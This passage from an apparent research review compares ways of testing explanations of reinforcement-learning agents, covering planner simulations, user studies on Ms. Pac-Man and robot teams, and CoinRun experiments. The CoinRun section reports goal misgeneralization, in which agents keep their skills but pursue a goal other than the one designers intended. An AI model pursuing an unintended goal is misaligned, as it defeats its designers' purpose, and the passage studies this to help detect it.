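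Chung and colleagues also tried predicting the DRC and IMPALA by simulation. They trained a world model alongside each agent, ran the agent's policy in it for five steps, and gave the rollout to the predictor. The agents never used this model. With an accurate model, simulation predicted both agents better than the explicit plans predicted MuZero and Thinker.

Simulation can thus predict an agent's behavior very well without explaining it. The real policy chose the simulated moves, so the rollout shows where the agent will probably go, but not what in the network led to those choices.

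The researchers then made accurate models harder to learn in three ways:

- They used a much smaller network for the world model. In one example, this model let a box pass through a wall and left out the blue square.
- They replaced a quarter of the agent's actions with standing still, which the model could not anticipate because it always predicted a single outcome.
- They displayed the player up to one step away from its true position.

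Action predictions generally lost less accuracy when they were based on the explicit planners' inner states than when they were based on simulation. A plan made with a faulty model is still informative if the agent follows it. In a simulation, a faulty model can produce a screen unlike any in the policy's training, and the policy may then act differently than it would in the real game. Neither approach was consistently more robust for predictions about the blue square. Knowing the agent's intended moves helps little if the model misplaces the agent or the square.

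These results don't carry over directly to ordinary MuZero. Chung and colleagues gave all the world models an extra loss for reproducing the screen, so MuZero's plan contained pictures. The blue square could appear in those pictures even though it was irrelevant to the reward. They also trained only one agent of each type for each of the three faulty settings. And a network that learns from 50,000 examples may extract information from a plan that a person would miss.

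### Guessing the goal of a Ms. Pac-Man agent

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested explanations on 100 people. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards: for eating dots, for eating energy pills and ghosts, for surviving, and for losing a life as fast as possible. Participants saw an explanation of an agent's decision and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions for each of four explanation methods, giving 400 answers per method. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

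| What the explanation shows | Accuracy | Average rating of own understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Heat map of what influences the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

With 400 answers, guessing would usually give a score within about 4 points of 25%, so the last two methods did no better than chance. The reward chart's advantage came mostly from the agent whose goal was to lose a life. Participants recognized it 50.5% of the time, probably because it was the only one with negative rewards. They averaged about 30% for the other three goals.

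When shown the sentence about the next action, participants identified the survival goal correctly 46.5% of the time. This may partly reflect a general tendency to answer "survive", which they did in 36% of all their answers to these questions. Choosing "survive" at random that often would give 36% correct answers for the survival goal. The heat maps misled people more systematically, with a wrong answer being the most common one for every goal.

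Participants' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, and the relationship varied by method. With the videos, accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones, while the corresponding figures for the next-action sentences were 29% and 21%. Accuracy did not correlate with participants' ratings of how easy the explanations were to use or how well they understood them. Participants felt they understood the next-action sentences almost as well as the videos, although the videos led to nearly twice as many correct answers.

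The study had no group without explanations, but the researchers partly made up for this by pairing each screen with all four goals equally often, so a person who looked only at the screen could expect to score 25%. The lack of a placebo matters more, because the best method shows what the agent did on another occasion, and a randomly chosen video of the same agent might have worked just as well. Such a video can reveal an agent's goal without containing anything about its computation.

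### Counting correct answers or collecting ratings

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) also measured correct answers. It studied teams of simulated robots in which each robot has its own policy and sees only nearby squares. The method uses records of the robots' behavior to determine which tasks come before others. It then generates summaries and answers to questions, such as that the robots must complete task A before task C and may also need to complete task B.

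In the first study, 20 participants answered questions about which robots do which tasks and in what order, six with the new summaries and six with summaries from an older method. They averaged 4.25 correct answers with the new summaries and 3.1 with the older ones. In the second study, 21 participants used explanations of when robots do a task, why they don't, and what they do next. They answered significantly more questions of all three kinds correctly with the new explanations. The "why not" questions come closest to the held-out test described above, because participants read an explanation of one failure and then predicted what would happen on another map.

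The studies compared the new method only with an older one, so they show an improvement over that method but not how much either kind of explanation helps compared with a placebo or no explanation. The older method left out conditions that were merely possible, and Boggess and colleagues think including them helped people predict more accurately.

The first study also shows how little ratings can reveal. Participants answered many more questions correctly with the new summaries but rated them significantly higher on only one of seven scales, completeness, even though they knew their scores before giving the ratings.

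*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) evaluates its method mainly through ratings and comments from eight experts in real-time strategy games. The method draws graphs of how quantities in a game affect one another, such as how the number of barracks affects the number of ranged units. On a five-point scale, the experts rated the graphs for individual situations 4.63 on average for helping them understand the agents and 4.75 for being consistent with the agents' strategies. The second rating reflects the experts' impressions rather than a measurement of that consistency.

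In a small prediction task, experts also gave eight correct answers out of eight with the graphs and four out of eight without them. If each expert answered one question under each condition, as these totals suggest, four experts did better with the graph and none did worse. Chance alone would produce a split this one-sided, in either direction, one time in eight. The graphs may also have given away some answers. One question asked which friendly unit type would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, and the graphs show such effects with arrows. Experts without the graphs could still see earlier states and another kind of explanation, so the task did not compare having a trace with having none. Zhang and colleagues describe the expert study as exploratory and too small for firm statistical conclusions.

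They also call their graphs faithful to the agent's behavior, meaning that the graphs predict its actions. In a smaller version of the strategy game, the graphs predicted 86.0% of actions correctly, compared with 80.3% for a decision tree. In the terms used here, this is evidence of usefulness, but the graphs are models fitted to records of play, and the paper states that they don't recover the agent's internal reasoning.

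### Two explanations that fit the same CoinRun levels

A prediction test can also fail to expose a wrong explanation because of the levels it uses. Suppose an agent is trained on CoinRun levels where the coin is always at the right end. One person thinks the agent goes to the coin, and another thinks it goes to the right. Both predict the same behavior on every training level, so testing on more levels of this kind can't distinguish between the two explanations.

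In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) separated the two explanations by moving the coin. They trained agents with the coin at the right end of the level, then tested them with the coin in random reachable places. The agents generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. "Goal" here describes the agent's behavior and doesn't imply that the network stores a goal in an identifiable place.

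Moving the coin doesn't separate the explanations in many levels, because an agent running to the right may still pick it up on the way. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent that ignored the coin collected it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the standard agent's small advantage may come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

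More varied training can make it true that the agent is pursuing the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents were much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level also learned to collect coins elsewhere.

After the coin is moved, at least two explanations of the agent's behavior remain: it may simply go to the right, or it may be heading for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested the second explanation by making the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and each time passed through it and kept going right, so the wall was not its destination.

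The value function had helped to train the policy, but the two had learned different things. The value function gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them. Someone who used these estimates to explain the agent's moves would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

A similar test can show which of two visual features an agent follows. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. The explanation that the agent looks for something yellow therefore predicts its choices better than the explanation that it looks for a line, although both fit the training levels perfectly.

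In all these tests, the agent still has to play competently. If changing the levels leaves it stuck or wandering at random, the result reveals little about which goal it had learned.

### What each test can refute

No single test covers every claim about an agent. For each kind of test, the table lists the claim it can refute and another possible reason for a negative result, which researchers need to rule out before they reject the claim.

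| Test | Claim it can refute | Another possible reason for a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Change an activation | The network uses this information in the stated way when it chooses a move | Copies of the information remain elsewhere, or the change puts the network in an unnatural state |
| Change the input | The action or value depends on this object in the stated way | The altered screen is unlike anything in training |
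| Train a new policy in a frozen world model | The model is accurate enough to replace the real game for training | The learning procedure fails for reasons unrelated to the model |
| Ask people to predict | The trace helps its readers anticipate the agent's behavior | People misread the trace, or the study is too small to detect the benefit |
| Move objects or change the levels | The agent pursues the stated goal in unfamiliar situations too | The agent can no longer play competently |
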